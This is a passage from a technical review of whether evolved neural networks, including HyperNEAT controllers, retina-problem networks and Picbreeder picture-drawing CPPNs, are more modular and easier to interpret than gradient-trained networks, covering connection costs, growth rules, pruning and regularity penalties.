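Clune could still often tell how a robot would move by looking at its network. When all four legs moved together, the weights leading to the four rows of outputs looked alike. When the front right leg moved out of phase, the top row, which controls that leg, often had a different pattern from the other three. The connections on the input side showed no obvious difference. In an informal test, Clune predicted the gait correctly for most runs.

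This example shows that behaviour can be read off grown wiring, but it was a fairly easy case. Most runs produced one of two gaits, so guessing would often have given the right answer. Each leg also had its own row, which made it easy to link an odd row to an odd leg. Knowing which leg differs doesn't explain how the network times its steps.

The patterns also depend on the coordinates the experimenter assigns. In another set of runs, Clune placed the legs in various orders along a single line. In 25 of the resulting gaits, three legs moved together and one did something else. The odd leg was the last in the line in 23 of these. A CPPN can separate a leg at the end of the line from the others with one boundary, but separating a leg in the middle takes two.

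HyperNEAT's regularity hurt its performance on irregular tasks. In one test, the goal was to match a list of target weights, 90% of them identical and the rest random. HyperNEAT found the common value within a few generations but still hadn't matched the random ones after hundreds more. On the walking task, Clune added a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees to some of the robot's 12 joints. HyperNEAT scored higher than both direct encodings with zero or one faulty joint. With eight or 12, both direct encodings scored higher, though not every difference was statistically significant.

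Clune then tried a hybrid, which evolved CPPNs for 500 generations before mutating the individual weights of the networks they had grown. It beat plain HyperNEAT by 64% with eight faulty joints, but by only 5% with none, which wasn't significant. The hybrid's wiring is a regular pattern plus separately evolved exceptions, so the growth rule no longer describes the whole network. Selecting for performance on irregular tasks can therefore favour wiring that is harder to read than plain HyperNEAT's.

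### The retina problem

Regular wiring can have any degree of modularity, so Clune tested modularity separately on the retina problem, expanding on a 2010 paper written with Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria. An artificial retina has eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each half can show 16 patterns, eight of which count as objects. In the "both" task the network must report whether both halves contain an object, and in the "either" task whether at least one does. A human engineer would build a detector for each half and then combine their answers.

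Clune's network had eight inputs, hidden layers of eight, four and two neurons, and one output, with up to 121 connections, including those from a neuron with constant activity. A network that kept the halves apart until the last step would use at most 69 of them, or 57%. Clune used the share of active connections as a rough measure of modularity, instead of *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. HyperNEAT's best networks used a median of 94% on the "both" task and 96% on the "either" task, and many used every connection. Some active connections may be weak, but at 96%, at least 47 of the 52 connections between the halves must be active, so a hidden split is unlikely.

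These networks also performed badly. Always answering "no" scores 75% on the "both" task, and Clune thinks HyperNEAT improved on that shortcut without judging the halves separately. FT-NEAT also did badly, and running either method for up to 30,000 generations made no qualitative difference.

On an easier task that depended only on the left half of the image, FT-NEAT scored above 95% in 17 of 20 runs, while HyperNEAT still struggled. A direct encoding can weaken the connections from the irrelevant right-hand pixels one at a time, whereas a CPPN has to weaken them with the same function that sets all the other weights. Clune suggests that HyperNEAT kept too many connections to ignore the right half. If so, the encoding was preserving useless connections, since the task and most of the search procedure were the same for both methods.

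HyperNEAT scored higher on almost every version of the problem when Clune made its networks modular by removing all connections between the halves except those into the final neuron. The exception was the "either" task, where scores fell slightly. With more generations, the split networks scored higher on that task too, but not significantly. The improvement was especially large on a task with two outputs, one for each half, which had been hardest for HyperNEAT. With the split, four of 20 runs on this task scored above 95% and none scored below 86%. Without it, HyperNEAT had mixed the halves, although the task doesn't require mixing them.

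Two remedies failed. Clune raised HyperNEAT's threshold for keeping a connection from 0.1 to as much as 0.99. Some settings left about as many connections as the imposed split did, but the networks still scored far below the split ones because HyperNEAT had removed the wrong connections. Clune also moved the left and right neurons further apart in the coordinates to make the boundary easier for a CPPN to find, but saw no gain.

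HyperNEAT did find the boundary in a much simpler problem, where the left output had to give the sum of the four left inputs and the right output the sum of the four right ones. Within 500 generations, all 20 runs scored above 98% of the maximum. The final network had no crossing connections in 19 runs and a single weak one in the other. This network has no hidden layers, so every crossing connection adds an error to one of the sums and directly lowers the score. Much of the difference probably arises because a network in the full problem can compensate for a crossing connection elsewhere, so removing one may not raise the score.

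### Deciding separately whether a connection exists

Verbancsics and Stanley replaced HyperNEAT's fixed threshold with the link expression output. HyperNEAT then creates a connection only if this output is above zero, so the CPPN can omit every connection across a boundary without pulling nearby weights toward zero.

They also tried starting evolution with a bias toward short connections. The first generation descends from a seed CPPN whose expression value is

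$$e = G(\Delta x) + G(\Delta y) + G(\Delta z) - 3$$

where *G* is a Gaussian with a peak of 1 and the Δs are the differences between the two neurons' coordinates. The value reaches zero only if the neurons share all three coordinates, and it falls as they move apart. Taken literally, this rules out every connection, because neighbouring layers lie 0.25 apart. But the first generation consists of slightly altered copies of the seed, which give a variety of local wiring patterns. A narrower seed measured distance only from left to right, the direction in which the retina divides.

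Verbancsics and Stanley tested eight versions of HyperNEAT on the two-output retina task, with 100 runs of 5,000 generations for each:

| Version | Runs that found a perfect solution | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low fixed threshold | 2% | 79% |
| High fixed threshold | 12% | 82% |
| Low or high fixed threshold, with weights seeded for locality | 0% | 76% |
| Threshold that rises with distance | 0% | 76% |
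| Link expression output, no seed | 12% | 84% |
| Link expression output, seeded for locality in all directions | 67% | 95% |
| Link expression output, seeded for left-right locality | 91% | 99% |

Neither the link expression output nor the locality seed worked alone. Without a seed, the output did about as well as a high threshold, and most of the resulting networks were close to fully connected. Seeding the weights for locality without the output did worse than using neither. The threshold that rose with distance produced wiring that looked modular, but it forced the CPPN toward extreme weights, and evolution then couldn't find the right weights.

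In the successful versions, the experimenters supplied much of the solution. They put the left pixels at negative *x* and the right pixels at positive *x*, then seeded the rule to favour connections between neurons with similar *x*. With that seed, 85% of runs ended with no connections between the halves. No version without a seeded expression output reached this result in more than a quarter of runs. The experiment shows that a compact rule can express a modular design and that evolution will keep the design if it helps. It is much weaker evidence that evolution would find the design unaided.

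A clean split wasn't necessary for a perfect solution either. With the left-right seed, 91 runs found a perfect solution but only 85 had fully separate halves, so at least six perfect networks had connections between the halves.

### Direct encodings without a connection cost

*The evolutionary origins of modularity*, by Clune, Mouret and Lipson, provides the control that these results lack for judging whether compact growth rules cause tangled wiring. Its encoding was direct, meaning that mutation altered the network's connections themselves. The networks evolved on the "both" version of the retina problem for 25,000 generations. In 50 trials the algorithm selected for performance alone. In another 50 it also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. It considered this cost only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more.

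With selection for performance alone, *Q* was 0.18, and the best division of the network never put the left and right pixels in different modules. With the connection cost, *Q* was 0.42, and the best division separated them in 56% of trials. So a direct encoding also failed to separate the two sides of the retina problem when nothing penalised connections. According to the paper, earlier attempts to evolve modular neural networks had failed unless they used learning during a network's lifetime, carefully varied tasks, or mutations that strongly favoured modules.

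The likely reason is that good solutions don't need modules. Clune, Mouret and Lipson searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and cost, and found perfect solutions throughout, including many that were high-cost and tangled. Selection for performance alone doesn't favor a modular solution over a tangled one that scores the same. But the lowest-cost good networks were modular, so adding a cost pushes evolution toward networks that are more often modular.

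The median network evolved with the cost had perfect accuracy, compared with 98% for networks evolved without it. Networks evolved with the cost also had fewer nodes and connections, which left fewer parameters to get right. When the experimenters took perfect networks and changed the task from "both" to "either", those evolved with the cost adapted in a median of three generations, compared with 65 for the others.

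The result held up under several variations. Counting connections worked about as well as measuring their length. Scattering the inputs at random positions still gave a *Q* of 0.35, so the effect doesn't depend on an experimenter having put the left pixels on the left. Replacing the cost with a random number as a second objective didn't produce the gain. Another research group, after reading a preprint, found that a connection cost also produced modules in evolved designs for computer chips. In a follow-up by an overlapping team, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that the cost also led to hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. (Sparse training of transformers applies a similar pressure through gradient descent.)

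This suggests that selection pressure is probably the main cause of tangled wiring in small evolved networks, but the encoding may also contribute. HyperNEAT did much worse than FT-NEAT when the task required ignoring half the retina, and the two methods used different encodings but were scored on the same criterion.

### A connection cost for HyperNEAT

If selection pressure were the only obstacle to modularity, adding a connection cost to HyperNEAT should produce modular networks, and at first it seemed to. *Evolving neural networks that are both modular and regular* (2014) reports that HyperNEAT with a connection cost produced networks that were more modular, more regular and better at their tasks than those produced without one. They also did better than networks from a HyperNEAT variant designed to encourage modules.

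But the tasks in that work had repeated or symmetric parts. When the two halves of a retina are mirror images, one symmetric function can wire both detectors. In *Does Aligning Phenotypic and Genotypic Modularity Improve the Evolution of Neural Networks?*, Huizinga, Mouret and Clune (2016) changed the patterns so that half of the left objects differed from the right ones. Over 30 runs of 25,000 generations, the connection cost no longer observably improved performance, and it didn't lead to a complete split between the two detectors. They suspect that even when evolution finds the split, improving one detector further requires adding irregularities to the CPPN, which break the split again.

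Dividing the growth rule worked better. Huizinga and colleagues gave the CPPN separate outputs for the left and right sides of the network, while still allowing connections between the sides. Most runs then reached perfect performance and evolved completely separate halves, without a connection cost. When the outputs divided the network into top and bottom instead, the networks were less modular than plain HyperNEAT's and performed no better.

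The task was the same in all these runs, so the structure of the growth rule evidently affects how modular the wiring is. As with the locality seed, the experimenters knew where the boundary should go. Forcing the network itself to split while leaving the CPPN undivided was less successful. Those runs were ahead of plain HyperNEAT early on, but by the end their advantage was no longer significant. A short rule that has to generate two different modules can apparently hold back both, since a mutation that improves one may damage the other.

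### Changing the task during evolution

Modules can also help when the task keeps changing. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who introduced the retina problem in 2005, alternated between the "both" and "either" tasks every 20 generations. They called these "modularly varying goals" because the subtasks stay the same and only their combination changes. According to Clune, their networks became highly modular and needed a median of 2,800 generations to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 21,000 for a fixed task. After each switch, the networks adapted in about three generations, often through a single mutation.

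Kashtan and Alon used a direct encoding, with no growth rule, and their networks for the fixed task were not modular. The experiments on connection cost also produced non-modular networks without a growth rule.

Clune couldn't reproduce the benefit of changing goals with either HyperNEAT or FT-NEAT. HyperNEAT's networks used 94–95% of their connections under changing goals, about the same as under fixed ones, and performance was worse than on the fixed "both" task. Clune's best guess is that one mutation could easily switch Kashtan and Alon's networks between tasks because their weights could take only a few values. With continuous weights, the same switch might take several mutations, in which case having modules to rearrange would bring little advantage.

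Varying goals did produce modules in the later experiments by Clune, Mouret and Lipson, which used directly encoded networks. At its strongest, the effect raised *Q* about as much as the connection cost did, and combining the two raised *Q* further. The effect was weaker when the task changed too slowly. Varying goals can therefore produce modules only in some set-ups, and it has not done so with HyperNEAT in the experiments described here.

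The order in which subtasks arrive also seems to matter. Lowell and Pollack, in *The Effects of Environmental Structure on the Evolution of Modularity*, evolved pattern classifiers on a single task, on subtasks presented in parallel, and on subtasks presented in sequence. Modularity tended to rise throughout the runs with sequential subtasks, but in single-task runs it tended to rise at first and then stagnate or decline. Measuring modularity only once can therefore mislead, because a network that looks modular early in evolution may lose its modules as selection continues.

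### Encodings that build the network in steps

HyperNEAT computes all its wiring at once, so its failures may not apply to encodings that grow a network over time. In *A novel generative encoding for evolving modular, regular and scalable networks* (2011), Suchorzewski and Clune compared HyperNEAT with one such encoding, their Developmental Symbolic Encoding, which combines ideas from HyperNEAT and cellular encoding. Its genome is a tree of routines, each a list of instructions. Running the routines divides neurons and whole layers and connects them in more or less regular patterns.

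The networks from this encoding were far more modular than HyperNEAT's, but the experimenters explicitly rewarded modularity in both. The comparison therefore shows that some compact encodings can produce modules much more easily than others when the score includes modularity, but not that growth produces modules when the score measures only performance.

Jessica Lowell's *Development as a Factor in the Evolution of Modularity in Biological Systems* comes closer to testing that. Lowell compared an algorithm based on L-systems, which are rewriting grammars broadly similar to Kitano's, with a non-developmental algorithm that modelled evolution in the same way. In preliminary results, the grown structures were more modular. However, Lowell's analysis included structures made of building blocks, treating each block as a node and each joint as a connection, and modules in such a structure may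 not behave like modules in a network that computes something.

*Developmental Encodings Promote the Emergence of Hierarchical Modularity* (Pollack and Lowell, 2016) and *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Modularity* (Lowell, 2017) both found that adding development to evolution promoted hierarchical modularity, in which the modules at one level can serve as the nodes of a larger network that is itself modular. In the 2017 work, development seemed mainly to stop modularity on a single level from dropping during evolution. Combining development with sequential subtasks produced strongly hierarchical networks.

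A hierarchy would help an analyst, who could work out the large parts before looking inside them. These results are also evidence that HyperNEAT is not representative of all compact encodings. However, they come from one research group, and none of this work tested whether a person could explain the networks it produced.

### Whether the modules do identifiable jobs

Separate wiring is only useful for circuit analysis if the separate parts do something an analyst can identify. The share of active connections, the number of crossing connections and *Q* all describe the wiring. Clune, Mouret and Lipson also looked for a more direct sign of function by searching each network for a pair of neurons, one whose output correctly answered the left half of the retina problem for every input and one that did the same for the right half. They found such a pair in 39% of trials with a connection cost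 and in none without one.

That is good evidence that the cost made some networks easier to read. An analyst who found those two neurons would understand the main steps of the computation, even without understanding the wiring that leads to them. But at least half of the networks evolved with the cost performed perfectly, so some perfect networks had no such pair and must have represented the answers in some other way, perhaps across several neurons.

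The connection cost also raised *Q* on a task with no independent subtasks. The network had to report whether any four of eight pixels were on, which requires information from all eight. *Q* was lower than on the retina problem but still higher than without the cost. Sparse wiring tends to fall into groups even when a task has no subtasks, so an analyst would be wrong to assume that every group has its own.

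Rewarding *Q* directly makes the problem worse. In another experiment, Huizinga and colleagues evolved HyperNEAT controllers for a six-legged robot that had to walk forward, walk backward, turn left, turn right, jump and crouch, with a separate input for each task. When the algorithm rewarded high *Q* as well as performance, the controllers became very modular but performed worse than those evolved with plain HyperNEAT. Huizinga and colleagues conclude that this modularity probably had no function.

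Rewarding modularity in both the CPPN and the controller raised performance significantly above plain HyperNEAT's, and some controllers divided into clearly separate groups of neurons. Performance was still orders of magnitude below what evolution can achieve by optimising the six tasks separately, so the problem remained mostly unsolved.

The retina problem makes modules unusually easy to interpret, because an experimenter can check a neuron's response to all 256 possible inputs and knows in advance which two subtasks to look for. The robot is a better test of what happens when the right division isn't obvious. Huizinga and colleagues gave each of the six tasks its own module by hand, but this brought no benefit. The modules that evolved were quite different, so a search for a jumping module and a turning module would have missed them. Their function wasn't clear from looking at the network,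 but videos of the robots suggested that they often separated neurons that generated a rhythm from neurons whose activity stayed constant.

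## Comparisons of evolved and gradient-trained networks with the same output

A good way to test whether evolved networks are harder to read than gradient-trained ones is to compare an evolved network with a gradient-trained one that behaves identically, so that a difference in legibility can't come from a difference in behaviour. Such pairs exist for a few pictures from the website Picbreeder, and in all of them the evolved network is much tidier. These networks are picture-drawing CPPNs, not grown networks, so the comparison is better evidence about search and selection than about compact growth rules.

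### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016 and let people breed pictures generated by neural networks. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The site crossed the parents' networks if there were several, applied mutations, and showed the next generation. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and other people could breed from them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used a record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

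Visitors to the site had no set target. If an egg mutated into a teapot, the visitor could start breeding teapots instead. Researchers call this kind of search open-ended because it collects interesting results without a final goal.

A separate CPPN draws each picture. For every pixel, it takes the horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y*, distance from the centre and a constant, and returns hue, saturation and brightness. Picbreeder used a version of NEAT that started from small random CPPNs and also chose each neuron's function from a list that included sine, cosine, Gaussian and sigmoid.

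These networks are unusually easy to inspect because all of a CPPN's inputs depend on two coordinates. An analyst can record a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel and display the result as a picture, which at 256 by 256 pixels covers all 65,536 inputs. The final image is a complete record of what the network does, whereas a single answer from a language model is only one sample of its behaviour. The analyst can then view the neurons' pictures in order and see how the network builds the image.

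### Single weights that control whole features

Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2018), in *The emergence of canalization and evolvability in an open-ended, interactive evolutionary system*, studied Picbreeder networks with weight sweeps, in which the analyst varies one weight over a range and watches how the output changes. According to the summary by Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, the networks commonly had separate controls for the features a person would want to vary, such as the size of an apple and the size or angle of its stem. They also tended to withstand harmful mutations.

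Mirror symmetry shows how a network can have this property. Suppose a neuron receives signals *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of which is the same on the left and right, so that *f*<sub>i</sub>(−*x*, *y*) = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*). The neuron applies its function σ to a weighted sum of them:

$$h(x, y) = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i f_i(x, y)\right)$$

Replacing *x* with −*x* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so *h* is symmetric for any weights. If an early neuron computes a Gaussian of *x*, every later neuron that depends on *x* only through that Gaussian will produce a symmetric pattern. Changing the weights between these later neurons can alter the picture a great deal without breaking its symmetry. A mutation can break the symmetry only by introducing *x* through another path.

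### The same skull by gradient descent

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture as an evolved network would have the same kind of organisation. Their main example was an image of a skull that Picbreeder users had bred.

They first had to convert the skull's network, because NEAT networks have irregular wiring in which a connection can skip many layers. Gradient descent did badly on the wiring as it stood. In three attempts with random starting weights, it got stuck each time without reproducing the skull. Kumar and colleagues therefore rearranged the network into ordinary layers, a process they call layerization:

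1. Sort the neurons so that each comes after all the neurons it depends on, and put neurons that can run at the same time in the same layer.
2. Where a connection skips layers, add neurons that pass the value on unchanged until the network needs it.
3. Give every neuron its original function, copy the evolved weights across, and set all the other possible weights between neighbouring layers to zero.

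The result is a conventional dense network that performs exactly the same computation as the original. Kumar and colleagues then trained the same architecture from random weights to match the skull's colour at every pixel. After 100,000 steps the two skulls looked identical.

The two networks' hidden neurons look very different. The evolved network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the rest are copies passed to later layers. Left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and some neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose or mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden patterns are a patchwork with a lot of fine detail that looks little like a skull. The left and right sides don't match until the output layer.

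Weight sweeps show a similar contrast. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. Most sweeps preserve the skull's symmetry, and the wink breaks it in an orderly way. In the gradient-trained network, the sweeps distort the skull in ways that have no obvious meaning, and they almost always break the symmetry.

A smaller example shows how two networks with the same output can respond so differently to a weight change. Suppose the brightness of a picture should be |*x*|, which rises equally on both sides of the centre. Network A has one neuron that computes |*x*|, and its output uses that neuron with a weight of 1. Network B has two neurons, one equal to *x* on the right and zero on the left, and the other equal to −*x* on the left and zero on the right. Its output adds them, each with a weight of 1, which gives the same picture. Raising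 one of these output weights to 1.5 makes the brightness rise more steeply on both sides in network A, but on only one side in network B.

Network B stores the same slope twice, which Kumar and colleagues call fracture. They call it entanglement when concepts that should be independent affect each other, for example if the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the plants in the background. A network with a fractured entangled representation (FER) has both problems. A network with a unified factored representation (UFR) represents each concept once and separately from the others. Kumar and colleagues treat UFR as an ideal that the Picbreeder networks approach.

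Both problems would make circuit analysis harder. If a network generates the left and right sides of a skull separately, a circuit that explains the left side won't explain the right. If two concepts are entangled, removing the components responsible for one will also damage the other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these problems may partly explain why researchers have had trouble understanding large models.

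### Whether the disorder is real

The apparent disorder might come from examining neurons one at a time. In network B, the sum of the two neurons is |*x*| and their difference is *x*, so an analyst who looked at sums and differences would find the symmetric feature. The same could be true of the gradient-trained skull network.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the neurons in a layer with the combinations along which activity varies most. This made the gradient-trained network's patterns slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. Second, they swept groups of weights in random directions. The evolved network's output still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the gradient-trained network's output was still distorted. They conclude that no choice of basis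 is likely to reveal a UFR in the gradient-trained network.

The random sweeps support that conclusion less well than they seem to. If the output weights of network B change by *tu*<sub>1</sub> and *tu*<sub>2</sub>, where *t* is the size of the sweep, the picture stays symmetric only if *u*<sub>1</sub> equals *u*<sub>2</sub>. A random direction will almost never satisfy that, even though network B has a simple basis that contains |*x*|. A random direction tests a typical basis, whereas an analyst would look for the best one. The sweeps do show that the order in the evolved network doesn't depend on a lucky choice of basis, because when nearly all the features in a layer are symmetric, so are nearly all their combinations.

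The gradient-trained skull is clearly less orderly neuron by neuron. But PCA is only one of many possible transformations, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can yet rule out a basis in which the skull looks much more orderly.

Kumar and colleagues also trained ordinary networks whose neurons all used ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The hidden layers of the ReLU network for the skull image contained recognisable skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out by the output. Individual neurons again look disorderly, so the mixture of sines, Gaussians and other functions isn't the cause. However, the cancellation means that at least some combinations of neurons are clean.

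The published sweeps are a selection, so they could be cherry-picked. Kumar and colleagues say they tried to show both networks at their best while staying representative of most of the weights, and they released every sweep so others can check. The contrast between the networks is clearer in some pictures than in others. For example, some weights in the gradient-trained apple network control the apple's size, but they also change the stem.

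Kumar and colleagues analysed three pictures in depth: the skull, a butterfly and the apple. The evolved butterfly becomes symmetric early in the network, while the gradient-trained version encodes the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple has separate parts for the background, body and stem, and changing one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. Three well-known pictures are a small sample, but Huizinga, Stanley and Clune had already found that separate controls were common across Picbreeder networks. The evidence about gradient descent is more limited because it comes mostly from copies of these three pictures.

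Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have FER too. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. These tests measure behaviour, not what happens inside the models, so they are much weaker evidence than the skull. Some researchers think trained networks are easier to understand than people assumed; *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites Cammarata (2026) for this view.

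### Retraining the evolved wiring

The two skull networks also differ in how many connections they use. The evolved network has only the connections that NEAT added, so most of the weights in its layered version are zero. Gradient descent could use every connection between neighbouring layers. Some of the disorder in the gradient-trained network might therefore come from the large number of available connections, and even a good search method could produce it.

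In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the evolved wiring and retraining the other weights. In the layered network, a weight of 0 means a connection is absent, and a weight of 1 usually passes a value on unchanged. The researchers kept the weights with these two values, redrew the others at random and retrained the network by gradient descent. Many of the hidden patterns came out symmetric, and the network was partly organised.

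So the wiring matters, but it isn't enough on its own, because training never recovered the original solution. Do and colleagues describe the result as fragile and dependent on the training settings. Kumar and colleagues did not get a usable skull image from the evolved wiring, though they trained it before converting it to layers.

Do and colleagues then looked for good wiring without using evolution. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts with a dense gradient-trained network and compares the patterns of the neurons in each layer. If two patterns are similar enough, it removes one of the neurons at random. It then retrains the remaining network and repeats. In one example, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, about 6% of the original. The remaining neurons had clearer patterns, many of them symmetric.

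Pruning may have uncovered structure that duplicates had hidden, or the retraining may have created it. Either way, gradient descent can produce a tidier network than the one Kumar and colleagues trained. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because three other pruning methods left similar numbers of weights but didn't produce networks as orderly.

To score a network, Do and colleagues add 0.5 to each non-zero weight in turn and ask a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images) to judge the new picture. The score is the share of weights that can change in this way while the picture remains recognisable as the same object:

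| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Adam optimiser | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon optimiser | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon with more internal steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Picbreeder original (probable) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The last row is probably the Picbreeder originals, because the other rows account for all the pruning methods and optimisers that Do and colleagues describe, and they report that their pruning method was the only one to score above zero. If so, the best gradient-trained networks score about 30% to 40% as high as the evolved ones. Even in the evolved networks, 37% of the weights for the skull and 43% for the apple fail the test.

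These numbers are useful for ranking the networks, but their meaning is less certain. Do and colleagues say a "yes" from the judge means the object is still recognisable, but in the prompt they print, "yes" means the picture has changed in a meaningful way, such as by gaining or losing a part. If they counted "yes" answers to that prompt, the score would measure how many weights control something visible, not how many are safe to change.

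The definition in the text favours robustness without testing for separate control of features, so a weight that does nothing would meet it. Adding 0.5 to every weight could also penalise networks with small weights. A dense network with 5,477 weights in 12 layers has about 21 neurons per layer, and the usual initialisation would give it starting weights of around 0.2. Evolved weights may well be larger, and if so, the same change would disturb them less.

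The tidy solutions were also hard to reach. The method worked on the skull with 12 layers, but the structure disappeared completely with 11 or 13. Do and colleagues found no such structure when they trained a single network to draw the skull, butterfly and apple. They did find it in networks trained on some pictures from outside Picbreeder, including a car and a cat, although it was weaker in scenes with several objects or a busy background. They estimate how many layers a new picture needs from how well the picture compresses. The estimate usually falls within six layers of the best depth, which is not very precise if an error of one layer can remove the structure.

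Do and colleagues explain this by counting solutions. A large network can draw a picture in a huge number of ways, and most of them spread each part of the job over many neurons. The share of tidy solutions shrinks as the network gets wider or deeper than it needs to be. This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics is contradictory. For a picture made from three basic parts, their table gives a tidy share of at most about 0.3% even at the best network size, yet elsewhere they argue that nearly all solutions at that size are tidy. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory.

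### Rewarding regular patterns

Do and colleagues changed the wiring. Sheppard and colleagues kept the dense architecture and changed what gradient descent rewards. They trained a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), to compress the activity of the network that draws the picture. The drawing network then has to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UFO}}$$

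where the first term is the error in the picture, the second is the error the UFO makes when it reconstructs the hidden activity, and λ sets how much the second term counts. A network with regular patterns is easier to compress, so it pays a smaller penalty.

In one version, the UFO compresses each neuron's 65,536-pixel pattern into two numbers and reconstructs it from them, aided by information about the neuron's layer and function. To keep the UFO from learning to reproduce irregular patterns, Sheppard and colleagues train it only on the pixels it already reconstructs best, which in this version are a quarter of them. The drawing network then has to adapt to the UFO.

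In tests on the Picbreeder butterfly, ordinary gradient descent again produced irregular patterns that lacked the butterfly's symmetry. With a UFO, more of the hidden patterns were symmetric, and some clearly showed the butterfly's main features. The improvement wasn't consistent across random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

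The penalty makes the patterns in gradient-trained networks more like those in evolved networks, but it doesn't necessarily produce a UFR. The version that compressed each neuron separately had many redundant neurons with regular patterns. A symmetric feature that appears many times is regular but not unified, because a unified feature appears only once. An analyst would probably find these networks easier to describe than the patchwork, but would still have to work out which duplicates matter.

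Sheppard and colleagues also tried UFOs on a small transformer that learned modular division. With UFOs, the network generalised to new problems in less than a tenth of the training steps it needed with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This suggests that regular representations can help a network learn, though the experiment didn't test whether people can read them.

Much of this work judges hidden patterns by eye, which is a weakness. Sheppard and colleagues mention that Xu (2026) applied total variation to the activations of picture-drawing CPPNs. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for patterns with a lot of fine detail. It could measure the patchwork in the gradient-trained skull network, but it wouldn't distinguish one smooth feature from ten copies of it.

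### What the human breeders contributed

Picbreeder differs from gradient training in what it selects for as well as how it searches. Gradient descent minimised the error on a fixed picture, while Picbreeder's visitors chose whatever they found interesting. They never had to look at the networks' wiring, so they couldn't have selected tidy networks directly, but they may have done so indirectly. People tend to like symmetric pictures, and a simple way for a CPPN to draw one is to compute something symmetric early and reuse it.

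Kumar and colleagues think the order in which evolution found the skull's features helps explain the difference between the two networks, as does the fact that NEAT starts with small networks. Left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, and the skull inherited both the symmetry and the face. Gradient descent took a more direct route to the finished image and never built on a symmetric ancestor.

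The best way to separate the effect of selection from that of NEAT is to keep NEAT and replace the people who select pictures with a fixed target. Woolley and Stanley (2011) did this in *On the deleterious effects of a priori objectives on evolution and representation*. According to Kumar and colleagues, NEAT networks evolved to match Picbreeder pictures had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Both sets of networks were encoded directly, so the encoding can't explain the extra size.

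This result is probably the most relevant to other evolved networks, but it measures size, and a larger network isn't necessarily fractured or entangled. Some of the copies may also have been inaccurate, because Earle and colleagues describe evolution toward a single target as failing on known Picbreeder images. If so, some of the extra structure could come from the difficulty of matching the picture rather than from a different way of drawing it.

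Replacing the people with another open-ended chooser would test the human contribution more directly. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models as the users. In each run, the models completed 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, choosing parents, publishing pictures and continuing from earlier ones. The human collection scored higher on most measures, including visual variety, where it scored 0.681, compared with 0.614 for the models at their default settings and 0.612 for random choices.

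People also seemed to take larger steps than models. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A model reached a similar car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues set out to reproduce the conditions of Picbreeder, not the quality of its representations, and they compared pictures and family trees instead of hidden neurons. Their results show that current models cannot fully replace human breeders, but they don't show whether networks bred by models are less tidy inside.

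*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) evolved networks in a set-up much like Picbreeder's, but with an automatic reward for compositionality in place of human choices. Compared with CPPNs optimised for structure alone, these networks more often used one hidden feature in several later neurons, and had more separate paths from input to output. Selection without people can therefore encourage reuse, which is one half of a UFR. But the networks were also more interconnected, and the paper describes the result as recombined features instead of independent structures. An analyst might find fewer duplicates but have more trouble isolating a part.

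### Why the tidy networks are not grown ones

The evolved and gradient-trained skulls differ in the search process, in what it selected for and in which connections were available. They don't differ in the way that HyperNEAT differs from NEAT, because a Picbreeder genome sets each of the CPPN's weights separately, as gradient descent does.

If a picture-drawing CPPN counts as a growth rule, it grows the picture. The reuse that theory predicts for compact rules then appears in the pixels. For example, one function produces both eyes because the CPPN runs it at every position. This reuse does not require the connections inside the CPPN to be regular, and UFR describes the CPPN's internal structure.

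Kumar and colleagues show that evolution doesn't inevitably produce tangled networks. This matters for grown networks because evolution finds their growth rules. But experimenters usually evolve controllers for a fixed score, which is closer to Woolley and Stanley's fixed targets than to Picbreeder, where people look at each generation and keep the images with features they like, such as symmetry.

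HyperNEAT's growth rules are also CPPNs, so they could in principle be as orderly as the CPPN behind the Picbreeder skull. An orderly rule might be easier to read, but the network it grows could still be dense and without modules, as HyperNEAT's networks were on the retina problem. For example, a single weight in the rule could control the strength of every connection on both sides of a network. Varying that weight would change the whole network symmetrically, but the analyst would still not know which connections perform the task.

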